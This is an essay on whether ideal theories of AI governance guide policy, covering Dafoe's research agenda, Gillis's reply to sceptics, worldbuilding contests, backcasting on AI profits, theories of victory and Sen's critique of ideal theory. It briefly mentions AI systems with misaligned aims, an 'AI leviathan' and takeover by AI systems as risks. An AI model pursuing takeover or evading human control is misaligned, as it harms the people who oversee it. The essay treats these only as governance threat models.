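# Do Ideal Theories of AI Governance Help Action, and How Many People Should Work on Them?

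## AI ideal governance and the objection that it does not help action

AI governance covers the norms, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. AI ideal governance is the part of that study concerned with what the institutions and norms should look like in the future, rather than what they look like now. It would include a draft constitution for an international AI agency that does not yet exist, but not an account of how companies lobbied against a particular safety bill.

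AI ideal governance is a small sub-field, and some people doubt that it should grow. Sceptics argue that describing a good future does little to help a legislator or a company director decide what to do next. They think a handful of people can write such descriptions while everyone else works on persuading policymakers. Defenders reply that policymakers need something to aim at, and that someone has to work out what it is. This dispute conflates the question of whether ideals can guide action at all with the question of how many people should work on them if they can.

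### The research agenda of 2018

The term comes from Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda he wrote at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. In his division of labour, AI safety researchers work on the technical question of how to build the systems, and governance researchers work on the institutions around the people who build and use them.

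He is concerned with extreme risks and lists four: a totalitarian state that AI surveillance makes very hard to dislodge, war between great powers, AI systems whose aims do not match human values, and the slow loss of things people care about as competition forces them to give those things up. He thinks the right institutions could greatly reduce these risks, and that without them it might take a technical miracle to come through safely. Anyone who believes this has a reason to ask what those institutions would be.

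Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and compares them to work on building a new city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how hard it will be to make them safe, and corresponds to finding out the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics corresponds to studying the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may harm one another in pursuing them. For AI, the parties are companies, governments and publics, and the outcome Dafoe fears most is a race in which rivals cut corners on safety. Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan. Dafoe asks, "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?" Researchers in this cluster work out which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and propose plans on which the parties might converge.

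Under values and principles, one of the cluster's three parts, Dafoe asks what publics, cultural groups, researchers, governments and corporations want from AI, what they agree on, and how to mediate where they conflict. He also asks whether there are principles that would adapt as people learn more about their own values, so that early mistakes do not become permanent. Two principles, security and autonomy, seem crucial to him, but he acknowledges that they are in tension.

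Under institutions and mechanisms, that tension becomes the problem of designing the least intrusive arrangement that would still work. Security may require central control over AI development, or else extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. The same institutions would also have to withstand capture by a would-be dictator and the tyranny of a majority. Countries have tried various combinations of elections, independent courts, federalism and the division of power to guard against these two dangers. Dafoe advises his colleagues to recruit the political scientists who study such devices instead of reinventing the subject.

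Dafoe gives positive visions a single paragraph. He doubts that the design work will produce a simple solution any time soon, so in the meantime he wants a simple, appealing picture of what everyone stands to gain from cooperation. He argues that if the benefits of safe AI and the losses from unsafe AI are both vast, it is foolish to quarrel over relative shares when the quarrel makes the safe outcome less likely. He offers the picture as motivation rather than as a design.

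Dafoe gives two reasons for spelling out a goal. People who know what they are trying to achieve can steer events better, and rivals who find the same vision attractive can coordinate on it. He also argues that the results matter now, not only later. The problems of governing AI today overlap heavily with those of the future, differing mainly in whose interests the institutions must represent, how much military and economic competition they must survive, and how high the stakes are. An international coalition to develop AI, for instance, would have to commit itself to a common good, assure its member countries that it was well run, and convince outsiders that it did not threaten them. Much of that can be thought through before such a coalition exists.

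The other reason is that some commitments are easier to secure now than they will be later. Dafoe's example is a collective promise to redistribute wealth from AI. People are more likely to agree to this before the money arrives because nobody yet knows who will hold it, people care less about money in the distant future than about money today, and a fortune beyond a certain size adds little to its owner's welfare. A later set of slides by Dafoe, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, presents joint work on a concrete version called a "windfall clause", under which firms would distribute to all of humanity any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The clause turns the broad principle that AI should benefit everyone into a commitment that a company can sign or refuse to sign.

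In the slides, Dafoe also adds a fourth area, policy, to the three clusters in the map of the field, and defines it as the translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. This fits his remark in the agenda that if researchers could produce a model of AI governance that was appealing, realistic, self-enforcing and robust, the problem would reduce to one of sequencing, or getting from the present to the future that everyone wants. A sceptic is likely to object that sequencing is nearly the whole problem, and that a finished model of the destination would leave most of it unsolved.

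Dafoe admits that ideal governance is the least developed cluster, both in his document and among the people who work on AI governance. He devotes nineteen pages to the technical landscape, fourteen to politics and four to ideal governance.

Five years later, a research agenda by a different group of scholars made much the same complaint. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the existing scholarship as primarily descriptive or policy-oriented. It calls for research on which ideals global AI governance ought to meet and how well the actual arrangements meet them, and it suggests borrowing from earlier work on democracy and justice in global institutions.

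More positive proposals now exist. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, includes a scheme in which governments define broad outcomes they want for their citizens and license private regulators to develop ways to audit and enforce them. It also argues that a central authority could perhaps manage AI safety from the top down, but not flourishing. None of these works includes a count of researchers, so they don't show how neglected the sub-field is today. At most, they make it plausible that the shortage Dafoe described lasted well beyond 2018.

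### How ideal is an ideal?

Rory Gillis, who defended AI ideal governance against its critics in 2022, uses the role of private laboratories in the safe development of AI to show how the approach differs from ordinary governance research. Researchers assessing that role usually start with the present, asking which regulations apply to the laboratories and what incentives they have. A researcher in ideal governance might instead ask what a laboratory committed to safety would have in its constitution, and which norms or values would guide it.

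The study of incentives might show that investors can dismiss the directors, and that the directors will therefore hesitate to delay a profitable release. It does not settle what the directors ought to be free to do. The study of constitutions might produce draft clauses on, for example, who may halt a release and who may overrule the halt, but we would still need to find out whether any investor would accept them.

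Gillis distinguishes ideal governance from utopianism, by which he means drawing up positive blueprints for institutions in the far future. Only some theories of ideal governance do this. His example of one that does not is sortition, the practice of choosing officials or decision-makers by lot. In an extreme version, a thousand randomly chosen citizens would spend several months, perhaps on full pay, studying the candidates for president, and would then vote on behalf of everyone else. People favour the idea partly because ordinary voters have little time to study candidates, so it is meant to remedy human limitations rather than assuming them away. Gillis still counts it as ideal governance because it rests on a view of what political institutions should look like.

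The word "ideal" has a longer history and a more exact meaning in political philosophy, where an ideal theory is an account of the best, or a fully just, arrangement. Philosophers who develop one often assume that everyone complies with the rules and that conditions are favourable, as John Rawls did in his theory of justice. A non-ideal theory is an account of what to do when people do not comply or when conditions are unfavourable. Laura Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012) identifies at least three contrasts that philosophers draw with these labels: assuming full versus only partial compliance, ignoring versus respecting what is feasible, and describing the final state versus improvements along the way.

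Work of the kind Dafoe describes is ideal to a different degree on each of these scales. He supposes that the parties can cooperate sufficiently, which comes close to assuming compliance. He is much more realistic about feasibility. He wants arrangements that powerful stakeholders have an incentive to accept and that remain politically stable, and he expects researchers to study voting rules and who receives which information. On the last scale, he mainly describes a final state and leaves the question of how to reach it to later work. So arguments against theories that ignore feasibility may not apply to his programme at all, though arguments against fixing on a final state may apply directly.

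Valentini and Gillis use "utopian" differently. Valentini uses it for theories that reject feasibility constraints on principles of justice, whatever period they cover, while Gillis uses it for blueprints of the far future. A plan for the year 2300 that took full account of human selfishness would be utopian in Gillis's sense but realistic in Valentini's. Gillis's sense is more useful for AI, since much of the doubt about ideal theories of AI governance is about planning for a world that nobody can yet describe.

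### The objection

A theory is action-guiding if it can change which of the available options a decision-maker should choose. Suppose a minister must choose between two draft bills. One requires AI companies to report their safety tests to a public regulator, and the other has them certify one another. A theory of ideal governance guides her action if it gives her a reason to prefer a bill she would otherwise have rejected. If it only makes her work harder for the bill she already preferred, it motivates her without guiding her action, though that may still be valuable.

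The distinction matters because the objection concedes the motivation and denies the guidance. Gillis sketches it in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Ideal theories of AI governance mainly motivate people; they do little or nothing to help anyone choose between courses of action.

Premise 2: A small number of such theories is enough to supply the motivation.

Premise 3: Work to influence policymakers does more good than writing further ideal theories.

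Conclusion: Most people in the field should therefore work on influencing policymakers, and only a few should write ideal theories.

Gillis tentatively attributes this view, which he does not hold, to a potential sceptic so that he can answer it. He also discusses two other objections: that ideal theories are dangerous because they suppress differences between people or encourage them to put ends before means, and that they demotivate their readers.

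Premise 1 has a respectable precedent in philosophy. Valentini traces the debate about ideal theory to frustration with such theory's lack of influence on real politics. She reports the critics' central charge that a theory assuming full compliance lets us recognise when people fall short but gives no guidance on how to respond. Her own examples show how this problem arises.

People can work out their fair share from an ideal, but they still have to look at the actual situation to find out whether it is the right amount to contribute. Suppose Sandra, a rich woman in an unjust society, gives away her fair share, the amount that would end poverty if every other rich person gave theirs. Nobody else gives anything, and she could easily afford much more, so many people would think she ought to give more. Hugh, who lives in the same society, does his fair share of campaigning for reform, five hours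 a week, while others stay at home. Five hours may be all he owes, because the cause is short of campaigners and extra hours from someone already active would make little difference. Valentini suspects that no master principle covers all such cases, and suggests that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power.

In an equivalent case for AI, the best treaty might require every country to halt training runs above a certain size. A government could learn from this treaty what to do if its rivals sign. If one of them refuses, the government has to decide whether to halt alone, settle for a weaker agreement or carry on, and the treaty does not contain the answer. This is a weakness of the ideal, but the government may still have learned from it which weaker agreement is worth having.

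How plausible Premise 1 looks also depends on which part of the sub-field one has in mind. It fits the positive visions well, because Dafoe asks for them to motivate cooperation, but it fits the work on institutions and mechanisms badly. Directors writing a laboratory's charter have to choose between clauses, and a theory of what a good charter contains is directly relevant to that choice. Someone who has read mostly grand descriptions of the far future could conclude that the whole sub-field consists of them.

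Premise 2 is easier to accept. One essay can inspire any number of readers. Gillis himself points out that different people respond to different things, which is a reason to want several visions, but several is still a small number. The objection as stated depends heavily on Premise 3 but gives it the least support. Checking it requires knowing what direct work with policymakers achieves and what another ideal theory would add.

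### Two claims inside the objection

The sceptic could be claiming either that ideal theories give no guidance or that they do not merit more effort than they already receive. Someone who holds the first view will usually hold the second as well, which is probably why the two are so often treated as one. But someone can also hold the second view while accepting that ideal theories give some guidance.

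The conclusion still follows if we weaken Premise 1 to say that ideal theories both motivate people and help them choose between policies, and extend Premise 2 to say that a small number of theories is enough for both purposes. The laboratory's directors may learn a great deal from the first good model charter, a little from the third and almost nothing from the tenth. By then, the scarce resource might be people who can persuade directors to adopt any charter at all. This could all be true even if the model charter was extremely useful.

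Conversely, ideal theories could deserve more effort even if they gave no guidance. If the field were losing good people because they had nothing hopeful to work towards, a few more ideal theories might be worth more than another policy brief. How much effort a kind of work deserves depends on its marginal value, meaning what one more person or unit of money would add given what others are already doing. Whether the work gives guidance is only one factor in its marginal value.

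The two claims also call for different evidence. One clear case of an ideal that rightly changed somebody's choice would refute the claim that ideal theories never give guidance. The claim that they do not merit more effort is a comparison, so even a hundred such cases would not refute it if an additional person would still do more good working with policymakers than working on ideal theory.

Dafoe's agenda offers only limited help with the comparison. He tells researchers to favour questions that are important, tractable, neglected and suited to their comparative advantage, and he considers ideal governance neglected. But he doesn't say how many people should work on each cluster, and he warns readers not to expect strong advice on what to prioritise. Gillis replies to the sceptic that ideals give policy positive objectives, which addresses the objection that ideal theory offers no guidance.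 One of his first readers accepted this reply, then asked why many people should do this work rather than applied policy.

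## How a positive objective can guide policy work

In reply to the sceptic, Gillis offers positive objectives, which are states of affairs that someone wants to bring about, as opposed to harms they want to avoid. A government with such an objective can ask whether any proposed law would bring that state of affairs closer. Gillis adds that the objective can start out as only a broad direction, which other people make more precise later.

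This reply relies on a division of labour in AI governance, where work ranges from macrostrategy (choosing broad, long-term aims and priorities) to setting technical standards and evaluating regulations after they take effect. Gillis places ideal theories at the macrostrategy end and thinks it uncharitable to expect each one to include a policy programme. That seems fair, but it means an ideal theory guides policy only if something useful reaches the people who write and apply the rules.

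### From an aim to a rule

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) describes the stages from research to implementation. Strategy researchers identify good high-level goals, and tactics researchers look for plans that would achieve them. Other people turn these plans into concrete policies, advocates press for their adoption, and civil servants and others carry them out.

Suppose the strategy researchers conclude that AI should make workers more productive rather than replace them. They hand this goal to the tactics researchers, who study why firms replace workers and find that the tax system favors spending on machines over spending on wages. The tactics researchers plan to remove this advantage. Policy developers turn the plan into a tax bill, advocates win support for it from a minister and a majority of legislators, and tax inspectors end up deciding for each firm which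 software replaces workers and which assists them.

A positive objective can fail to guide policy work if it is too vague. "AI should benefit everyone" rules out almost no plans, so researchers working on tactics have to choose their own aim. An objective can also fail if no workable plan would achieve it, or if the only workable plan needs powers that no government has.

The bill's wording can cause a subtler failure. A program that lets one clerk do the work of three assists that clerk and replaces two others. If the bill counts this as assistance, the government will reward the layoffs it wanted to prevent. Inspectors will probably notice first, so they need a way to tell the people who chose the aim. Gillis mostly describes how aims guide practice, though he does say that people should treat a utopia as a possible, revisable destination.

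Advocates must accept amendments to win votes for a bill. If they know what the bill says but not what it is for, they can't tell a harmless concession from one that defeats its purpose. So a clear aim can help people quite late in the process, even if they have never read any ideal theory.

Some policy researchers think that governments currently lack such an aim. Jung's *The new politics of AI* (2025) complains that the policy debate has mostly been about how to accelerate AI safely, and that discussion of what ends AI should serve is "sorely missing". *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, observes that governments have struggled to say what it would mean for AI to go well. This supports Gillis if governments are short of ideas, but another ideal theory may not help them much if they already have plenty and can't agree on one.

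### The future of work

Gillis takes his main example from the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021), a report that draws on workshops and interviews with more than 150 people. He contrasts two futures. In one, machines take over dull tasks, and people do fulfilling jobs that call for skills such as empathy or critical thinking. In the other, machines do all the work, if that is possible, and people enjoy their leisure. Anyone who prefers the first has a reason to develop AI that works with people, while anyone who prefers the second has a reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work.

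The report divides its visions differently from Gillis. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021), a summary by two of the report's contributors, lists six visions, and Gillis's future of fulfilling jobs combines two of them. In "fulfilling jobs", machines handle unsafe and boring tasks, but the policies for getting there are stronger labour unions and more worker involvement on company boards. AI that works with people belongs to "human-centric AI", in which society decides against excessive automation and taxes it where necessary. The basic income appears under "civic empowerment and human flourishing", roughly where Gillis puts it, although that vision reduces people's need to work rather than removing it. The remaining three visions are about sharing prosperity, reforming large companies and helping workers move between jobs.

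The difference matters for policy because AI can work with people without making their jobs fulfilling. Catenacci (2022), summarising the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says the main challenge to fulfilling jobs is the danger that AI makes work worse through closer surveillance and aggressive production targets. For example, a warehouse system that times workers' every movement still needs those workers. A minister who wanted fulfilling jobs but funded only AI that complements labour might get more warehouses like this. Stronger unions would at least give the workers some power to resist.

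Even with this correction, the example shows how an ideal can change a decision. According to Catenacci, the present tax structure favours automation. Two finance ministers who agree about every fact could still be right to respond differently if their goals differ. One who wants human-centric AI should remove the advantage. A minister who wants a society with little need to work has a reason to keep it and tax the resulting profits instead, since slower automation would delay her goal.

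But many decisions don't depend on which future one prefers. The participants disagreed sharply about work, and one camp regarded a basic income as an admission of failure because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute. Russell and Susskind nevertheless conclude that both camps need a radical change of direction in education and science, and a fair distribution of the gains from automation. An education minister could start changing education now without taking sides. They also say that none of the six visions is unambiguously achievable or desirable, so the report offers possible objectives without choosing one.

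### Worldbuilding

Gillis mentions worldbuilding as a popular way of setting broad objectives. It means constructing a detailed and coherent fictional world, as novelists and scriptwriters do before writing a story. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, offered $100,000 in prizes for worlds set in 2045. Under the rules in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, had to have existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China had to have kept an uneasy balance of power, without a major war or other global catastrophe, and the future had to look bright.

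Entrants to the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding competition wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure for each year. They also wrote two stories about a day in somebody's life, made a piece of art, music or video, and answered questions, including how their world had avoided an AI arms race and whether wealth had become more or less equal. All the parts had to be consistent with one another. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page records entries from 144 teams in 44 countries.

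One of the winning entries begins with a Chinese campaign in 2024 to automate local administration. Some provinces go further and use AI models to set tax rates, or combine AI with prediction markets, in which traders bet on the results of policies. The experiments go well and other governments copy them, until countries are competing to be better governed. Then, in 2038, military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea react to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments, and for about a day China and the United States each believe that the other is invading. The scare leads to the Delhi Accords of 2040, under which governments merge the leading AI projects into a single international effort to make AI safe and suppress advanced research outside it.

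Nobody could adopt this story as a policy objective, since part of it is a near-war. Its more useful idea is that governments need to become better at making decisions before they can handle advanced AI safely. That suggests trying out new institutions in cities and provinces now, while mistakes would still do little harm. The entry's writer draws this lesson too, but doubts that the real world will be so lucky and warns readers not to conclude that AI safety will take care of itself.

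Because entrants have to write a timeline, they can't simply announce that the great powers cooperated. They have to date the treaty and say what brought it about. But they also control every actor in the timeline, so the Chinese reforms succeed because the writer needs them to. Worldbuilding is therefore a good way to find out whether a future is coherent, but not whether anyone could get there.

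The institute hoped the entries would point to policies it could investigate and perhaps advocate. It reported that several of its policy initiatives had come out of a worldbuilding event in 2019. The announcement doesn't name the initiatives, so it is hard to tell how much they drew on the fiction.

### Backcasting, with the profits of AI as an example

Backcasting starts from a desirable end state and works backwards to the decisions needed to reach it. Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, in *Integrated Backcasting*, trace it to energy studies after the oil shocks of the 1970s. A backcaster would choose a desirable energy system and ask what it would take to build it, whereas a forecaster might project energy demand and ask how to meet it. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years, a range that suits most discussions of advanced AI.

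Governments already use this method. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) publishes a guide in which workshop participants start from a future they have chosen and identify the changes it would require. They test and refine the list, choose a pathway, and draw up an action plan that puts the main steps and decisions on a timeline. The department recommends the method for finding out what would help or hinder the desired future.

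In the World Economic Forum's report, "shared economic prosperity" is a vision in which AI has made the world economy ten times larger and people everywhere share the benefits. To use this vision as the end state in an example, suppose more specifically that by 2060 every person on Earth receives $1,000 a year from the profits of AI. The figures that follow are only illustrative.

With eight billion people, the payments would come to $8 trillion a year, less than one per cent of an economy ten times the size of today's, so the world could afford them. Some institution would have to collect the money and pay it out, including to people without bank accounts and people whose governments might prefer to keep it. People would have to trust that institution by the 2050s, so it would probably have to start making small payments in the 2040s.

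Before that, it needs a source of money, and the windfall clause from Dafoe's slides is an obvious candidate. With a $1 trillion threshold, a firm that made $1.5 trillion in profit would hand over $500 billion, or about $62 per person, so the end state would require sixteen such firms. If thirty firms made $800 billion each, the clause would yield nothing, even though their combined profits would be $24 trillion.

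So the money would have to come from a clause with a much lower threshold, from taxes, or from publicly owned shares in AI companies. For taxes to work, countries would have to agree, perhaps in the 2030s, on where an AI company earns its profits. Otherwise, companies could move to a country that had not signed the agreement. Russell and Susskind mention a global tax regime as one way to pursue this vision. The order of the steps also matters. Catenacci reports the worry that human skills could lose so much value that a few billionaires end up owning all the significant assets. By then, these owners might be able to block any redistribution.

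Someone campaigning for the windfall clause might have counted each company that signed as a success. The backcast suggests that a signature on a clause with a trillion-dollar threshold may be worth very little, and that the campaigner should ask for a lower threshold, even if fewer companies accept it, or work on international tax talks instead. Dafoe's argument that companies will promise more before they know who will be rich is a reason to start soon. The backcast meets the test for guiding action, because the campaigner would otherwise have chosen a different option.

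The backcast shows only that the end state would be hard to reach without something like these steps. It does not show that anyone will take them, and it does not justify the end state. A reader who thinks that poor people should receive more than rich people, or that governments should spend the money on hospitals, would choose a different end state and might reach different decisions today.

### What "avoid catastrophe" leaves open

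*AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a 2024 post by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, argues that the field's existing objective of avoiding catastrophe isn't enough. A theory of victory, a term borrowed from warfare, describes the conditions for winning and a broad strategy for achieving them. For AI, victory would be "existential security", meaning that the risk of AI destroying humanity or its prospects is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan their future carefully.

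The standard is demanding because small risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* in every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 per cent within a century and about 63 per cent within a thousand years. The post infers that any non-negligible risk will eventually lead to catastrophe. This follows only if the yearly risk does not fall too quickly. If the risk keeps halving, the total can remain small for ever.

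Convergence Analysis expects two benefits from aiming for security rather than trying to avoid each danger separately. The first is clarity, much as a beginner at chess finds it easier to learn one sound arrangement of pieces that avoids most opening traps than to learn every trap. The second is coherence, since a measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, an agency with the power to shut down any AI project would reduce the risk of an accident, but a would-be dictator would badly want to control it.

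The post discusses three candidates. One is a moratorium, in which countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold. It would be secure for as long as it lasted, but it would require unprecedented coordination. Another is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. This would make enforcement easier, but mistakes in its design could be permanent. The last is defensive acceleration, developing protective technologies fast enough to stay ahead of harmful ones. It puts no technology permanently off limits, but it isn't always clear in advance which technologies will be protective.

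Suppose all three were equally likely to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would have no reason to prefer one to another, even though people's lives would be very different. They would live without the most capable AI, under an authority they might be unable to remove, or among powerful technologies that many groups control. One commenter on the post favoured the leviathan partly because a permanent moratorium would have to end before humanity could settle other planets. That reason matters only to people who care about other planets. Estimates of the risks wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what a good future contains.

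A positive aim may also matter when the risks differ. Suppose policy A has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and leads to a safe future worth 50, while policy B has an 89 per cent chance and leads to one worth 80, on a scale where catastrophe is worth zero. A is safer, but B has the higher expected value, at about 71 compared with 45. Many people would refuse to give up even one percentage point of safety for a better future, and they can use the values only to break ties. But that refusal is a view about what matters, and the goal of avoiding catastrophe does not determine how much other value one should give up for a little more safety.

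Several choices therefore need a positive aim: who should hold power in a safe world, how to divide the wealth, whether people should go on working, and how to trade safety off against other goals. Convergence Analysis settles only a small part of this. It wants an endgame to keep humanity's options open and avoid locking in even a mediocre future, but it says that an endgame is not a description of human flourishing. The philosopher William MacAskill's "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, is a more ambitious aim that also leaves the final destination open.

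Later work on theories of victory shows that many decisions don't depend on these choices. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI without a takeover by AI systems, a war or a seizure of power by a small group. Almost all nine support better cybersecurity at AI companies. They differ over whether the United States should extend its lead over China, which looks less valuable to people who want to preserve a balance of power. An official in charge of export controls would therefore need to consider this debate, which a cybersecurity official could safely ignore.

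This does not clearly support ideal theory, though. Delaney and colleagues trace the disagreements to empirical uncertainties, such as how fast AI will progress and how far it will change the balance between countries. Two people who want the same future could hold different strategic visions because they expect different things to happen. In that case, better forecasts would help them more than better ideals. The theories of victory give good reason to think that governance needs a plan, but weaker reason to think that it needs a picture of the good society. BlueDot's *Unit 3*, part of a course on AI governance, now assigns the comparison of the nine visions and lists the Convergence Analysis post as optional reading, so newcomers to the field are at least learning to think in these terms.

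As Gillis acknowledges, negative aims also have the advantage of requiring less agreement. Nearly everyone thinks extinction would be bad, but participants in the World Economic Forum's workshops couldn't agree on whether it would be good to stop working. When a decision can be made on safety alone, it is probably wise to leave out the question of what future would be good.

### Is the path of AI too uncertain?

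Gillis considers uncertainty a particularly hard objection to his view. If nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do in twenty years, or who will control them, any positive objective will probably rest on a mistake.

Some readers of the worldbuilding contest's announcement thought that no plausible story could satisfy its ground rules. The rules required that AGI had existed for five years and that the balance of power between countries was steady. These readers expected AI far beyond human ability within a couple of years of AGI, or at least large shifts in power between countries. One of them worried that the stories would communicate wrong assumptions. An organiser replied that the rules were deliberately conservative and changed one thing at a time, and were not a claim about the most likely future. That is a reasonable way to run a contest, but a government that took its objectives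 from the winning entries would also adopt their assumptions.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) takes this worry further. It examines manifesto-style texts by people who fear an AI catastrophe, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics who emphasise present harms. It concludes that such narratives can enter policymaking and leave less room for other approaches. If that is right, a mistaken vision does more harm than an unused plan, because officials may stop looking for alternatives.

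Gillis's first reply is to choose aims that don't depend on controversial claims about the technology and that people could reach in several ways. The $1,000 payment is one such aim. The money could come from a windfall clause, a tax or public shareholdings. The aim does depend on somebody making the profits, but it doesn't matter whether that is one company or thirty. An aim such as "an international agency controls the single most powerful AI system" would be pointless if there were a hundred systems of similar power.

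*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, another post from Convergence Analysis, recommends testing strategies against several plausible futures rather than one forecast. The theory-of-victory post adds that a robust theory of victory will probably be a set of conditional instructions, with a different endgame and strategy for each scenario. CFG's report *AI Preparedness* selects twenty policy options for Europe because each performs well in all five scenarios it considers.

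The reply works, but it has a drawback. The more futures an aim has to fit, the less it rules out, and an aim that fits all of them may be no more useful than the vague goal that broke the chain of stages at the start. CFG's selection also shows that researchers can find robust policies without a detailed ideal. They still need a standard for judging how well an option performs, and CFG uses Europe's strategic position, which is a modest positive objective. The five scenarios can't show whether a strong Europe is enough to aim for.

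Gillis's other reply is that planning can be worthwhile even if nobody carries out the plan. Suppose we decide that automating all work would be ideal, then discover that it is impossible. We would still have learned that we value leisure, and we could look for ways to spread it more evenly, perhaps by reducing inequality. This is true, although there may be easier ways to learn that we value leisure.

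Dafoe makes a stronger version of the argument in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). He considers how countries might control AI internationally if military competition made it dangerous. He predicts that any blueprint written many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail", because the possible situations vary too much in the role of governments, the nature of the risks and the points where anyone could exercise control. He still recommends the attempt, quoting Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He says that his reading, research and conversations on the problem have taught him a lot that he finds hard to write down but could apply when a particular situation arises.

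Dafoe draws a comparison with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and in Dafoe's account this helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others foresee that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to agree on controls in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe, technical details and the personalities of a few officials, none of which Wells could have foreseen. Dafoe concludes that the field needs experts with broad knowledge and the trust of people in power, so that they are ready to write a plan when the time comes. He estimates, without offering data, that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written product, such as the expertise, reputation and connections that researchers gain from doing it.

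This answers the uncertainty objection to planning, but it supports ideal theory less than it first appears to. If the main benefit of drafting a constitution for an international AI agency is what the drafters learn, they might learn as much by spending the same year in a foreign ministry. They would probably learn more there about what governments will accept, but less about what to propose if governments became willing to accept a great deal.

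## Whether comparing policies requires a picture of the ideal

Backcasting starts from a desired future, but most officials start from a short list of options, perhaps two draft bills and doing nothing, and have to judge which is best. It isn't obvious that a picture of the ideal society would help them.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks that people can compare policies without a picture of the ideal. He made the argument in an article, *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006), and developed it in a book, *The Idea of Justice* (2009). The book calls a theory "transcendental" if it describes a perfectly just society instead of comparing imperfect ones. Sen argues that such a description is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between policies. If he is right, a researcher could design an ideal international AI agency and still not know which of two treaties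 to recommend, while a colleague who had never thought about the ideal could choose correctly.

### Mountains, paintings and wine

The claim that an ideal is unnecessary is the easier half to defend. Sen (2008) defends it with an analogy to mountains in *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture with the same title as the book. We may be certain that Everest is the highest mountain in the world, but we only have to measure Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley to find out which of them is higher. His political example is the campaign against slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The campaigners did not first agree on what a perfectly just society would look like, or suppose that abolition would create one.

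Sen uses an example about paintings to argue that knowing the ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two options. Someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dali doesn't need to know which picture is the greatest in the world. If an expert tells them it is the *Mona Lisa*, they still don't know which of the other two to choose.

The mountain example gives less support to this second half. Mountains differ in height along a single scale, so we could rank them correctly, if indirectly, by how far each falls short of Everest. Paintings differ in many ways at once, and one that resembles the *Mona Lisa* in its colours may be much worse than one that doesn't resemble it at all. Sen makes the same point with wine. A person who prefers red wine to white might still prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red than white is.

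A policy can bring a country closer to the ideal in one respect and still make it worse overall. In an ideal world, AI companies would test their systems honestly, and nobody would need to inspect them. But a government that dismissed its inspectors tomorrow would probably make its country more dangerous. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that when a market cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting more of the others does not necessarily make it more efficient.

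Even a careful measure of closeness to the ideal depends on how much weight each value gets. Suppose a perfect AI law would score 10 for safety and 10 for openness to new companies. Bill A scores 9 for safety and 4 for openness, while Bill B scores 6 and 8. If both values count equally, A falls short of the ideal by 1 + 6 = 7 points and B by 4 + 2 = 6, so B is closer. If safety counts three times as much, A falls short by 3 + 6 = 9 and B by 12 + 2 = 14, so A is closer. The ideal is the same in both cases, and Sen's complaint is that a description of the perfect society doesn't supply the weights.

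Someone who has the weights can also compare the bills without the ideal. With equal weights, the bills' own scores add up to 13 for A and 14 for B. With triple weight on safety, they add up to 31 for A and 26 for B. The winners are the same as before because a bill's distance from the ideal is *V*(ideal) − *V*(bill), where *V* is the weighted score. Since *V*(ideal) is the same for both bills, it cancels out when we compare them. The philosopher David Wiens similarly argues that we usually pick out the ideal using values we could apply directly to the real options.

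Bénicourt (2010), in *Unlocatable Justice*, a review of Sen's book, objects that comparing two mountains is easy because everyone already agrees to measure height. People arguing about justice often disagree about what to measure, for example liberty or collective happiness. This is a fair criticism of Sen, who deliberately offers no single measure. But it shows only that comparisons need a shared measure, and people can agree on one without knowing which mountain is the highest.

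### What Rawls's principles can rank

Sen's main target is John Rawls, but Valentini argues in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?* that Sen misreads him. Rawls defends principles, not a perfect set of institutions for real countries to copy. His principles are that everyone should have the same basic liberties, people should have fair equality of opportunity, and economic inequalities should benefit the worst off as much as possible. Different societies need different institutions to satisfy these principles. In a society full of racial prejudice, fair equality of opportunity may require affirmative action, which would violate the same principle in a society without prejudice. A theory of this kind can also justify the AI inspectors. If its principle is that companies must not expose the public to serious danger, it calls for inspectors wherever companies cheat.

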